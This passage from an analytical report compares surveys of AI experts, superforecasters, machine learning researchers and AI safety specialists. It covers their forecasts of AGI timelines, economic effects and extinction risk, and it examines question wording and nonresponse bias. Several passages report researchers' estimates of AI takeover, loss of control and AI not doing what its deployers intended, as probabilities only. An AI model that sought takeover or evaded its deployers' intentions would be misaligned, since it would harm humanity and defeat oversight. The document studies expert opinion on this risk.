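| Share of LEAP's experts who will describe AI progress as "rapid" in 2030 | 23% | 14% | 26% |

Superforecasters were more optimistic than experts only on drug discovery, so they don't give lower estimates for everything about AI.

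These gaps are small next to the eightfold difference in the XPT's extinction estimates. The main reason may be that the two studies covered different subjects, though they also recruited experts differently and surveyed them at different times. The 14 LEAP questions cover topics such as driverless cars, mathematics and electricity use, and none is about the probability of extinction. Two people can agree about what AI will be able to do in 2030 and still differ by a factor of ten on the probability that it will kill everyone. The LEAP risk figures given earlier, 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress, are for the median expert of the whole panel, so they don't show whether economists and computer scientists agree about risk.

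### What a test on 60 people can miss

"No significant difference" can mean that two groups agree or that the sample was too small to detect a disagreement. The second is a real possibility here, and Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons between professions have less statistical power than comparisons that use the whole panel. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports answers from 63 computer scientists, 57 people in industry, 60 economists and 97 policy researchers.

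The researchers measured the gap between groups with Cliff's δ (delta). If one person is picked at random from each of two groups, Cliff's δ is the chance that the first gave the higher forecast minus the chance that the second did. It is 0 if neither group tends to be higher and 1 if everyone in the first group is above everyone in the second. Across all the forecasts, the gap between experts and superforecasters was 0.098, so a randomly chosen expert would give a higher forecast than a randomly chosen superforecaster about 55 times in 100 if there were no ties.

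With 60 people in each group, the gap in the sample has to be at least about 0.21 to be significant on a Mann–Whitney test. If the true gap between two professions were 0.1, about the same as the one between experts and superforecasters, the test would detect it only about 15% of the time. The true gap would have to be about 0.3 for the test to detect it 80% of the time. The gap was 0.37 for the 2030 driverless car forecasts, where the median expert's figure was more than double the median superforecaster's. So a single non-significant result rules out only very large differences.

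The large sample also explains why experts and the public look so different. Their forecasts differed by a statistically significant amount on 91% of questions, even though the average gap was only 0.16. With more than 1,000 members of the public and nearly 300 experts, a gap of 0.08 is enough to be significant.

Taken together, however, the 408 comparisons are more informative than any one of them. If every pair of professions had a true gap of 0.1 on every forecast, about 60 comparisons should have been significant. Only 32 were, which is about what one would expect if the typical gap were 0.05. This calculation is rough because it treats all the gaps as equal, when a few questions could have large gaps and the rest none. But it suggests that the professions are, on the whole, closer to each other than experts are to superforecasters, and that small samples alone don't explain the finding.

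### A vote share reported as a probability

The 23% in the last row of the earlier table is a vote share, which the institute at first reported as a probability. LEAP gave panellists three descriptions of AI in 2030. In the "slow" one, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "moderate" one, it can do nearly all such jobs that take up to five days, and driverless cars can go anywhere. In the "rapid" one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans in most fields, and automated researchers do years of work in months or weeks.

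The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, distinguishes three questions that the institute had run together:

- What is the probability that progress will be rapid?
- What is the probability that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

The report's main text presented the result as an answer to the first question, and a footnote described the second, but the survey had asked the third.

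A panellist's best forecast of the share of the panel that will choose "rapid" can be quite different from her own probability of rapid progress. Suppose she thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it. If it doesn't, she expects 20% to choose "rapid" anyway, because people will disagree about what they have seen. The share she expects on average is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Her best answer depends on how the institute scores her. If it penalises the square of the error, which is the rule titotal says LEAP used, her best answer is 36%. If it penalises the size of the error, her best answer is 20%, the more likely of the two outcomes.

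Most panellists probably didn't work through this. The question took up three and a half pages, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster on the panel later said that he had answered the wrong question. If most people gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original description happens to be right. If most answered the question as written, the average expert may well think that rapid progress is less likely than 23%. Nobody can tell from the data which happened.

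The institute corrected the wording but still defended the question. In 2030 the researchers will be able to score predictions of the panel's answers, whereas people may still disagree about whether progress has been rapid. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, argued that even if a stubborn panellist would answer "rapid" whatever happened, it would still be useful to know what that person expected everyone else to say. He also objected to calling the error important, because each of the report's five main findings rested on several pieces of evidence.

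titotal accepted that a mistake in one question out of 18 didn't discredit the others, but thought this was one of the few questions about AI progress in general and the one that readers were most likely to quote. The stubborn panellist also shows what is wrong with asking only about the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to choose "rapid" might think that rapid progress is a coin toss, or might think that the panel will answer at random. titotal's solution is to ask people directly for their own probability, then add a question about the panel that can be scored.

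A commenter on the post had a different complaint, that even the slow scenario is ambitious. It includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median date of mid-2032 for a reliable general household robot. Because there was no option for less progress, panellists who expected very little would have to choose "slow", and the scenario might have given others the impression that this much progress was the minimum to expect.

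This also makes differences between groups hard to interpret. Superforecasters predicted that 14% of the panel would choose "rapid", nine percentage points below the experts' own prediction. They may have thought rapid progress was less likely, or had a different idea of how readily experts would call progress rapid.

### AGI dates and AI's impact on society

LEAP's eighth survey ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median AGI date of 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

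For those dates, AGI meant a commercially available AI system that could outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. Running it could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panel would agree that such a system existed. The median was 80% for both groups. Panellists then gave a date assuming this would happen.

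Assuming that AGI arrives this century, the experts' median answers gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it arrives this century lowers these figures to 20%, 40% and 60%. AGI would then become as likely as not sometime in the late 2050s rather than by 2050, though this calculation combines medians that may come from different people.

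Like the question about rapid progress, this one depends on what the panel will agree to. This time the organisers asked for the probability that a majority would agree, so the result is a probability. But an expert who thinks her colleagues will be slow to admit that AGI exists should give a later date than she expects AGI to arrive.

Superforecasters gave an earlier date than experts for another milestone too. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of the software tasks they can complete by how long a skilled person would need. The median expert expected a system to succeed on 80% of eight-hour tasks by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037. In the first three surveys, superforecasters had usually expected less progress than experts when the two groups disagreed.

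Superforecasters' opinions also seem to have changed a lot since the XPT. In the 2022 follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070. The 2026 answers imply about a 40% chance by 2047. Some of the change is due to the definition of AGI, which left out physical work in 2026. The two groups of superforecasters may also have differed, but neither explanation seems likely to account for a change that large.

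LEAP asked one question twice, which gives cleaner evidence of change over time. Panellists estimated how AI's impact by 2040 would compare with that of earlier technologies, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. The scale puts credit cards at level 7 (a technology of the decade), electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. In spring 2026, experts on average gave a 35% chance to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10. The superforecasters' figures were 34%, 23% and 8.5%.

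Among people who answered both times, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 in summer 2025 to 8.06 in spring 2026, and the superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' average rose by 0.39 levels in nine months, more than their initial gap of 0.36 with the experts. Comparing experts surveyed in one year with superforecasters surveyed in the next could therefore have shown no gap. The public's average rose only slightly, from 7.18 to 7.25.

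A technology can rank high on that scale by doing enormous harm. In a separate question, the organisers asked whether AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive or negative. About 70% of superforecasters expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 58% of experts and 42% of the public. The public was also much more pessimistic than experts about particular effects. Only 37% of the public thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 58% of experts. Personal relationships were an exception, with 68% of experts and 67% of the public expecting AI to make people worse at forming meaningful ones, compared with 51% of superforecasters.

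These answers can't be converted into a probability of catastrophe. A person can think that AI will most likely be good for the country and still put the chance of disaster at 10%, and the question could not record both opinions.

### Economists and the consequences of rapid progress

LEAP suggests that economists expect about as much AI progress as computer scientists and industry staff do, but the groups could still disagree about what that progress would lead to. Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked economists and other groups about both AI progress and its effects for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

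The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. After excluding those who didn't meet their criteria, they had 69 economists, 27 people from the AI industry and 25 AI policy researchers, and they combined the last two groups as "AI experts". Of the 54 superforecasters they approached, 38 took part, along with 401 members of the public. Most of the economists specialized in growth and technological change (43) or the economics of AI (24). Only two came from the group of Nobel laureates and other famous economists the researchers had also invited. European and junior economists were overrepresented, so the researchers weighted the responses to correct for this.

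Participants received scenarios for 2030 much like LEAP's and estimated the probability that a panel of experts would judge each one the best match. Economists gave 39% to slow progress, 47% to moderate and 14% to rapid. Superforecasters gave 45% to slow and 13% to rapid, and the public gave 41% to slow and 18% to rapid. All the groups, including the AI experts, thought rapid progress the least likely.

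They also forecast the American economy, overall and under each of the three scenarios. The table compares the overall medians for around 2050 with those for the rapid scenario. Annual growth is the average over five years. Labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

| Forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
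|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth, overall | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Annual GDP growth, rapid AI progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Labour force participation, overall | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Labour force participation, rapid AI progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |

Economists' and AI experts' overall growth forecasts differed by half a percentage point. When both groups assumed rapid AI progress, the gap widened to 1.8 points, with economists expecting less growth. The same assumption brought their forecasts of the share of people in the labour force closer together, with economists expecting a slightly higher share than AI experts did.

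When economists explained why powerful AI might not transform growth, they most often said that new technologies spread slowly. Electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to show up in productivity figures. They also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, an ageing population, trade wars and lower immigration.

Each group's forecasts were very uncertain, so the differences between groups are less meaningful. For growth around 2050 under rapid progress, the median economist gave a range of 1% to 7%, with a 10% chance that growth would be lower and a 10% chance that it would be higher. The AI experts' range was 2.3% to 9.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that differences between groups are small compared with disagreement within them.

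They also looked at whether experts' disagreement came from the pace of AI or its consequences. Experts' different expectations about what each scenario would bring accounted for more of the variation in their long-run economic forecasts than the different probabilities they gave the scenarios. This contradicts an argument, which they attribute to Cunningham (2025), that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ over whether very capable AI will arrive.

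Rough arithmetic with the economists' figures shows how this could be. If we treat the medians as averages, an economist who raises the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 24% raises her overall growth forecast for 2050 by only about 0.1 percentage points, because she expects rapid progress to add only about one point to growth. If she keeps the 14% but accepts the AI experts' view of what rapid progress would do, her forecast rises by about 0.25 points. The XPT's follow-up survey had a similar result for extinction risk, where most of the gap between AI experts and superforecasters remained when they assumed that AGI had arrived.

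Economists' growth forecasts are a poor guide to what they think about extinction. Some mentioned that existential risk could reduce growth in the rapid scenario, but a median forecast describes only the middle of a person's expectations. An economist who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and one who puts it at zero could both give a median growth forecast of 3.5%.

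## Surveys of machine learning researchers

AI Impacts recruits for ESPAI by listing everyone who recently published at certain venues, finding as many of their email addresses as it can, and inviting them all. LEAP's organisers instead looked for prominent people, and the XPT's advertised for volunteers. ESPAI invitations don't depend on views about risk or on research topic, so someone whose only paper was about compressing images gets the same invitation as someone who works on AI safety. Until 2023 the venues were two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. That year the organisers added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

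AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes almost all of its questions as identical to those of 2016 and 2022, so changes in wording can't explain much of the change in forecasts between rounds. The table's last two columns give the year by which the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance of HLMI (machines do every task better and more cheaply than people) and of FAOL (machines could take over every occupation).

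| Round | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) gives the participation figures for the 2016 survey. The 2024 row is from Portfolio, which also gives the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059 instead of 2060. In 2024 the organisers received 2,052 responses to 19,874 invitations, but almost a quarter of the responses came from people who should not have been invited. Removing those left 1,580.

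The 2024 survey invited everyone who had published at these venues, but the leading AI companies have been publishing less there. The organisers therefore thought these companies' staff were probably underrepresented. LEAP also underrepresented them, so neither study is a good guide to what people at the leading labs think.

### Four versions of the extinction question

In 2023, every respondent divided 100% probability among the five long-run outcomes of HLMI. The organisers then randomly assigned each respondent one of three direct questions about human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The first was about the probability that future AI advances would cause it, the second was about the probability that they would do so within one hundred years, and the third was about the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause it.

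| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad outcome, assuming HLMI | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same, through loss of control | 661 | 10% | 51% |

With the time limit, the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell by six percentage points. With samples this size, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 80, so the effect is probably real. It's small, which suggests that most people who worry about extinction expect it within a century if it happens at all. This version is the closest of the four to the XPT's question about 2100, though it still includes disempowerment.

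The answers about loss of control are harder to explain. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control should be no more likely than extinction from AI in general. Yet more respondents gave it a probability of at least 10%. The difference is only four points, which would happen by chance about one time in ten, but respondents didn't treat the narrower event as less likely. Perhaps they think nearly all the risk comes from loss of control, or perhaps a specific cause makes a disaster easier to imagine.

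The first question produced the lowest estimates, even though it covered the broadest outcome. Respondents also had to assume that HLMI would exist, which should have raised their estimates. The mean was 9%, against the 16.2% that Kestin and Soares report for the general extinction question. The answer format probably explains some of the difference. In the first question, each percentage point given to disaster had to come from one of four other outcomes, whereas in the others people could write any number without considering what else might happen.

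Changing the wording can therefore double ESPAI's median, from 5% to 10%. In log odds, that increase is about a third of the gap between the XPT's AI experts and superforecasters. But all four questions asked for a percentage, so the table doesn't show how people would have answered if the organisers had first shown them examples of very small odds.

Questions that don't ask for a probability give a different impression. Portfolio mentions a survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. This is compatible with ESPAI's results, because a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 10% can still worry more about misinformation. In ESPAI's 2024 round, 83% said that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46% said the same of powerful AI with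 badly set goals.

### What changed between rounds

According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median doubled because the share of respondents answering at least 10%, already 47% in 2023, reached half.

Across the three direct questions combined, about 46.5% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10% in 2023, and 51% did in 2024. In 2024, 26% gave at least 25%. Concern probably rose, but by much less than the medians suggest.

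In the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), Grace and colleagues report that the share of respondents giving at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023, and the mean estimate fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%, where it had been since 2016. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) also moved 13 years closer. The mean risk estimate therefore fell as respondents came to expect HLMI sooner, although shorter timelines might be expected to increase concern.

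Dropout may have contributed to the fall in concern between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Only 73% of respondents finished the 2022 survey, compared with 95% in 2023. If those who dropped out in 2022 were less worried than those who finished, the 2022 figures were too high and concern fell less than it seems, but there is no direct evidence that they were less worried.

The 13-year jump in the HLMI forecast between 2022 and 2023 doesn't come from a similar jump in expectations about particular tasks. In both rounds, the organisers asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a good high school history essay. On average, respondents in 2023 expected these to become feasible only one year earlier than respondents in 2022 had, and they gave later dates for 11 of the 32. They also gave later dates than respondents in 2016 for 15 of the 18 tasks that appeared in all three rounds.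 ChatGPT's release may have changed researchers' general sense of where AI was heading more than their view of any one skill.

### The gap between tasks and occupations

The HLMI and FAOL questions describe almost the same event, but the forecast dates were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. No difference between professions in LEAP is nearly as large. Machine learning researchers would seem extremely sceptical if they were asked only about occupations, but if they were asked only about tasks, their forecasts would be close to those of LEAP's experts, whose median date for AGI was 2050.

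Grace and colleagues point to two differences in how they asked the questions. One is that they told respondents before the HLMI question to assume that scientific activity would continue without major disruption, but didn't repeat this for FAOL. Someone worried about a war or a long economic collapse might therefore have allowed for it only in their FAOL answer.

The second difference is what respondents had just been thinking about. Before the FAOL question, they estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They also named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated and estimated a date for it. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably led them to give later dates for FAOL. People who answered the HLMI question were not prompted to think about the hardest task, though the definition of HLMI covers every task.

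The organisers' method of combining answers may also widen the gap. They fit a curve to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities, then average all the curves and find the year when the average reaches 50%. They record "never" as 100 million years. Suppose a fifth of respondents think some job will always need a human. Their curves stay near zero, so the overall average doesn't reach 50% until the average of the other curves reaches 62.5%, which could be decades later. The 2023 figures are consistent with this. The dates for a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, but the dates for a 50% chance were 69 years apart.

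Averaging is one of several ways to combine respondents' curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that fitting a curve to each answer and combining the curves both require judgement calls. A published ESPAI date therefore depends partly on how researchers analysed the answers.

Another question in the survey gives some support to the earlier dates. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. When Grace and colleagues projected that pace forward without acceleration, the median area reached human level in 19 years. That is close to the 24 years implied by the HLMI forecast and far from the 93 implied by FAOL. But a researcher's area might be speech recognition or game playing, and human-level performance there wouldn't mean that machines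 could do a surgeon's job.

Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report, covers a newer and much smaller survey, which Cybernews ran in October 2026 with 103 people who had written AI papers. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Of the respondents, 22% said AGI already existed, and another 44% expected it within five years. With so few respondents, the true share behind the 22% could easily be anywhere from 15% to 31%. The survey's definition leaves out physical work and cost, both of which HLMI includes, and the survey took place almost two years after ESPAI's latest round. Both differences probably help explain why its respondents gave earlier dates than ESPAI's.

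### Differences within the sample

ESPAI's respondents share a profession and a recruitment source, so differences between subgroups may show whether experience or employer affects their estimates, but mostly neither seems to. Grace and colleagues found that seniority had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. If long experience of building AI systems made people more or less worried, senior researchers' estimates should have differed from the others'.

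AI Impacts reports that researchers in industry and in academia both gave median probabilities of at least 5% for extinction or disempowerment. Both groups therefore show some concern, but their estimates could still differ. For example, one group's median could be 5% and the other's 10%.

Respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) sooner than those who took it in North America. They also gave higher median probabilities of human extinction or disempowerment than respondents overall. Researchers with first degrees from Asia were 84% as likely as the average researcher to answer the survey.

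How much respondents had thought about the subject mattered more. They rated how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, from "very little" to "a great deal", and those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a higher probability. But on the extinction questions, the median answer among those who chose "very little" or "a little" was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

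Both findings can be true because so many people answer 5%. On the question about extremely bad outcomes, about a fifth of respondents gave at least 5% but less than 10%. Opinion can differ quite a lot between two groups while the median answer in each is still 5%.

The result also bears on whether researchers say 5% when they mean something far smaller because they have little experience with small probabilities. People who have spent time on AI risk have presumably had more practice, so if inexperience inflated the answers, they should have given lower figures than their colleagues. They gave higher ones. But their practice may have come from arguments that AI is dangerous, which could have raised their estimates even if the practice itself lowered them.

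### Who didn't answer

Critics of ESPAI suspect that worried researchers were more likely to reply than their colleagues.

The organisers left risk out of the invitation so that the topic wouldn't influence who responded. But the invitation linked to earlier rounds, and some recipients may have recognised the organisers' names or their connection to the AI safety community. AI Impacts replies that the linked pages didn't emphasise extinction, and that invitations with different logos and affiliations had similar response rates.

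Paying respondents $50 should also help the survey reach researchers who have never thought about extinction, because the money is worth as much to them as to those who have. The organisers found that payment raised participation. They also announced the survey in advance and sent many reminders.

A person could still open the survey, dislike the questions and leave. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any. They could see at most three pages before they had to answer something, and only the third mentioned extinction. If all of them would have given extremely bad outcomes less than a 5% chance, the share of people giving at least 5% would fall from 58% to about 49%, just enough to put the median below 5%. But most people who abandon a questionnaire on the first page probably leave because they are busy.

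The organisers also looked up demographic details for many people who hadn't replied. Most groups had responded at similar rates. Women were about two-thirds as likely to take part as the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. They made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their lower response rate had little effect on the results. This kind of comparison can detect bias related to gender or country but not bias related to opinion, since nobody knows the opinions of the people who didn't reply.

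Some of the other answers suggest that the sample was not full of AI safety advocates. In 2023, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future AI risks were due to misunderstandings of AI research "almost entirely" or "to a large extent". Slightly more respondents wanted AI progress to speed up (39%) than to slow down (35%).

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite worry, that surveys like this may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. That would make the forecast dates too early, but the effect on the risk figures is less clear, because someone who expects very powerful AI may also think it is more dangerous.

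### How far the median could fall

The survey can't constrain the median answer among everyone invited without an assumption about the people who didn't reply. Of those invited, 15% replied, and 58% of those respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%, so they made up about 9% of everyone invited. If everyone else had answered zero, the median would be zero.

That seems unlikely, so it is more useful to ask how much response rates would have to differ to change the result. In the sample, researchers who give at least 5% outnumber the rest by 58 to 42, or 1.38 to 1. If they are *r* times as likely to reply as the rest, the ratio among everyone invited is 1.38 divided by *r*. When *r* is above 1.38, they are a minority of those invited and the true median is below 5%.

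An *r* of 1.38 isn't large. With an overall response rate of 15%, it means that 17.4% of the more worried group and 12.6% of the less worried group replied. Comparisons by gender, country or employer could miss this gap of about five percentage points. The median is about as sensitive in the other direction. If researchers who gave at least 10% were only 60% as likely to reply as everyone else, the true median would be 10%.

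If *r* were 2, the true median would be the answer of the respondent about 35% of the way up the ranking. Up to 36% of respondents may have given zero, so the published percentages show only that this answer lies between zero and 5%. If it were 1%, the gap in log odds between 5% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would shrink by roughly 60%, before allowing for the different questions the two groups were asked.

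AI Impacts has some evidence about the likely size of *r*. It accepts that people in the AI safety community are probably more likely to take part, but says there are few of them. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought a great deal about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which is the answer anyone working on AI safety would presumably choose. If all of these respondents gave at least 5%, removing them would lower the share giving at least 5% from 58% to 53% and leave the median at 5%.

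Other researchers refuse to answer because they disapprove of the survey. AI Impacts says it knows of a few, and that a tiny informal poll suggested they could be around 10% of the people who didn't reply, though it doubts the figure is that high. If that poll were right and all of them would have given less than 5%, the share giving at least 5% would again be about 53%. Each correction alone leaves the median unchanged. Together they reduce the share to about 49%, and the median falls below 5%.

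The survey is much better evidence for the weaker claim that many machine learning researchers take the risk seriously. Even if those who gave at least 5% were three times as likely to reply as the others, they would still be nearly a third of everyone invited. A threefold difference is hard to believe, because AI Impacts found that the median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject, and they had little reason to seek out the survey.

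Another team's results suggest that the uncertainty around ESPAI's 5% median is fairly wide. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML the year before, the same kind of list that ESPAI used in 2016 and 2022. Grace and colleagues report that 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part (about 20%) and that the median probability given to "extremely bad" outcomes was 2%, compared with 5% in the ESPAI surveys before and after. Response rates were similar, so low participation can't easily explain the difference. It might be due to who ran the survey, the year, or the tendency of medians to jump between round numbers.

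Nonresponse is a bigger concern for the 2024 round, which had a response rate of 10%, half the 2016 rate. AI Impacts could argue that few people would recognise the survey in 2023, because it had just expanded from two venues to six. But in 2024 it invited authors from the same six venues, and the 2023 results had been in the news. Some of the small rise in concern in 2024 could therefore come from a change in who replied.

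## Surveys of AI safety specialists

For more than a decade, people who study AI's long-term dangers have given higher estimates of AI risk than people who build AI systems. In Müller and Bostrom's 2012–13 survey, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, people in the philosophy of AI and other speculative fields put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at about 20%, compared with about 7% among people in ordinary technical AI research.

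AI safety has no equivalent of a conference author list, so surveyors have to reach specialists through employers or events. The choice of employer or event strongly affects the results, because some safety organisations are far more pessimistic than others.

### The 2026 summit

The 59 attendees who answered the Summit on Existential Security's survey in February 2026 gave a median risk estimate of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of their answers ran from 14% to 50%. The full range was 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more. The lowest answer matched the median in AI Impacts' 2023 survey of machine learning researchers, though the questions differed.

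Attendees also expected AGI early. The summit defined AGI as AI that could automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the median attendee gave it a 50% chance by 2033. The middle half of the dates ran from 2031 to 2036, and nobody named a year after 2045. LEAP's experts, who answered two or three months later, gave a median of 2050. LEAP's definition left out physical work but set a higher standard for everything else. The difference in definitions probably doesn't explain all of the 17-year gap, and the few months between the surveys can't explain much of it, so a good part must come from who answered.

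Attendees who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Differences in timelines therefore account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. Two attendees who both expect AGI in 2033 could easily give risk estimates of 15% and 50%.

The 25% also includes permanent disempowerment, which specialists may consider much more likely than extinction. In a comment on the results, Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would lead to literal extinction within 300 years about a quarter of the time. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction. If the summit's attendees divided their risk in the same way, their median of 25% would include about 6% for extinction.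 That would be twice the 3% that AI experts gave in the XPT, whereas the full 25% is about eight times as high.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) runs the summit and chooses who may attend. According to CEA's announcement *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, a committee of eight advisers picked some guests for their work and for how much they could help other attendees. CEA also asked about 25 people to recommend contacts who might be less well known in other parts of the community. It expected about 160 guests and said it was not trying to gather the people doing the most valuable work. If the organisers built the 2026 list in a similar way, a sceptic could attend only if someone in the network thought to invite one. The 59 also include only those who agreed to share their answers.

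One critic complained that the organisers had invited like-minded people, meaning people close to effective altruism and to the circle around two shared offices, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. The critic roughly estimated that this cluster represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and objected that the published results presented its answers as what the field's leaders believe.

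The organiser who replied gave good reasons to doubt that the memos swayed many answers. The organisers recommended some memos at the start but soon ranked them by attendees' votes, and many people had probably answered the survey before reading any.

The organiser defended the invitations by saying that an event about existential risk would naturally select such people. Another commenter replied that other groups care about existential risk too, and listed five, including academic machine learning researchers, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and people close to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit known for its pessimism about AI. One attendee thought that about half of the five were decently represented. Inviting more academics would probably lower the median, but inviting more people from MIRI would almost certainly raise it.

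The same problem affects the estimated dates. The writer titotal, who criticised LEAP's question about rapid progress, pointed out that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to go into AI safety. People who worry about the harms of present-day AI often call themselves AI ethicists and are unlikely to attend such a summit.

### Two surveys of safety organisations

Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, surveyed people working on long-term AI risk in May 2021. He sent the survey directly to MIRI's research team and to people who had recently left OpenAI. Contacts shared it at OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). It reached about 117 people, and 44 answered.

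Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity had not done enough technical research on AI safety. Bensinger also asked how likely this was to happen because AI systems had not done what the people deploying them intended. Neither question specified a time frame. The table gives medians calculated from the anonymised answers Bensinger published, leaving out one person who gave ranges.

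| Affiliation | Respondents | Too little safety research | AI not doing what deployers intended |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 5 | 80% | 70% |
| Open Philanthropy | 4 | 17.5% | 42.5% |
| CHAI | 2 | 39% | 39% |
| OpenAI | 6 | 12.5% | 26% |
| FHI | 10 | 10% | 15% |
| None given | 16 | 20% | 35% |
| All | 43 | 20% | 30% |

On the second question, the odds implied by MIRI's median are about 13 times those implied by FHI's. This gap is wider than the eightfold one between AI experts and superforecasters in the XPT, even though the MIRI and FHI respondents all think about AI risk for a living. With five people in one group and ten in the other, the exact ratio is unreliable, but the difference is too large to ignore.

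The kind of work people did seems to have mattered less. The median answer to the second question was 35% among the 26 people who said they did only technical safety research, and about 17% among the ten who said they did only governance or strategy. But four of the technical researchers were from MIRI, and without them that group's median falls to 30%.

Even Bensinger misjudged his colleagues' views. In 2017 he predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five of these organisations would give more than a 10% chance to something close to his first question. In 2021, 11 of 19 (58%) did.

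It's also unclear how bad an outcome the respondents had in mind, so the 30% isn't an estimate of the chance of extinction. Bensinger would have counted the loss of a tenth of the future's value, while a commenter pointed out that Toby Ord uses "existential catastrophe" only for the loss of most of that value. One respondent, who gave 20% to both questions, saw that the wording could cover either the destruction of the world or a wonderful future that could have been even better, and tried to answer for something in between.

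Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett had surveyed a similar population nine months earlier, in August 2020, and published a summary in 2021. They invited 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied, a response rate of 56%, which is far higher than in any ESPAI round. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time, was 10%, and the mean was 23%.

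Their question covered war and deliberate misuse as well as AI that does not do what people intend, so it should have produced a higher figure than Bensinger's second question, but its median was a third as large. The larger share of MIRI staff in Bensinger's survey, which was suggested as an explanation when the two teams compared results, can't be the main reason. MIRI staff made up five of the 27 people who named an employer in his survey and one of 43 in the other, but removing those five leaves Bensinger's median at 30%. Among his 16 respondents who named FHI, CHAI or Open Philanthropy, all of which both surveys approached, the median is 25%.

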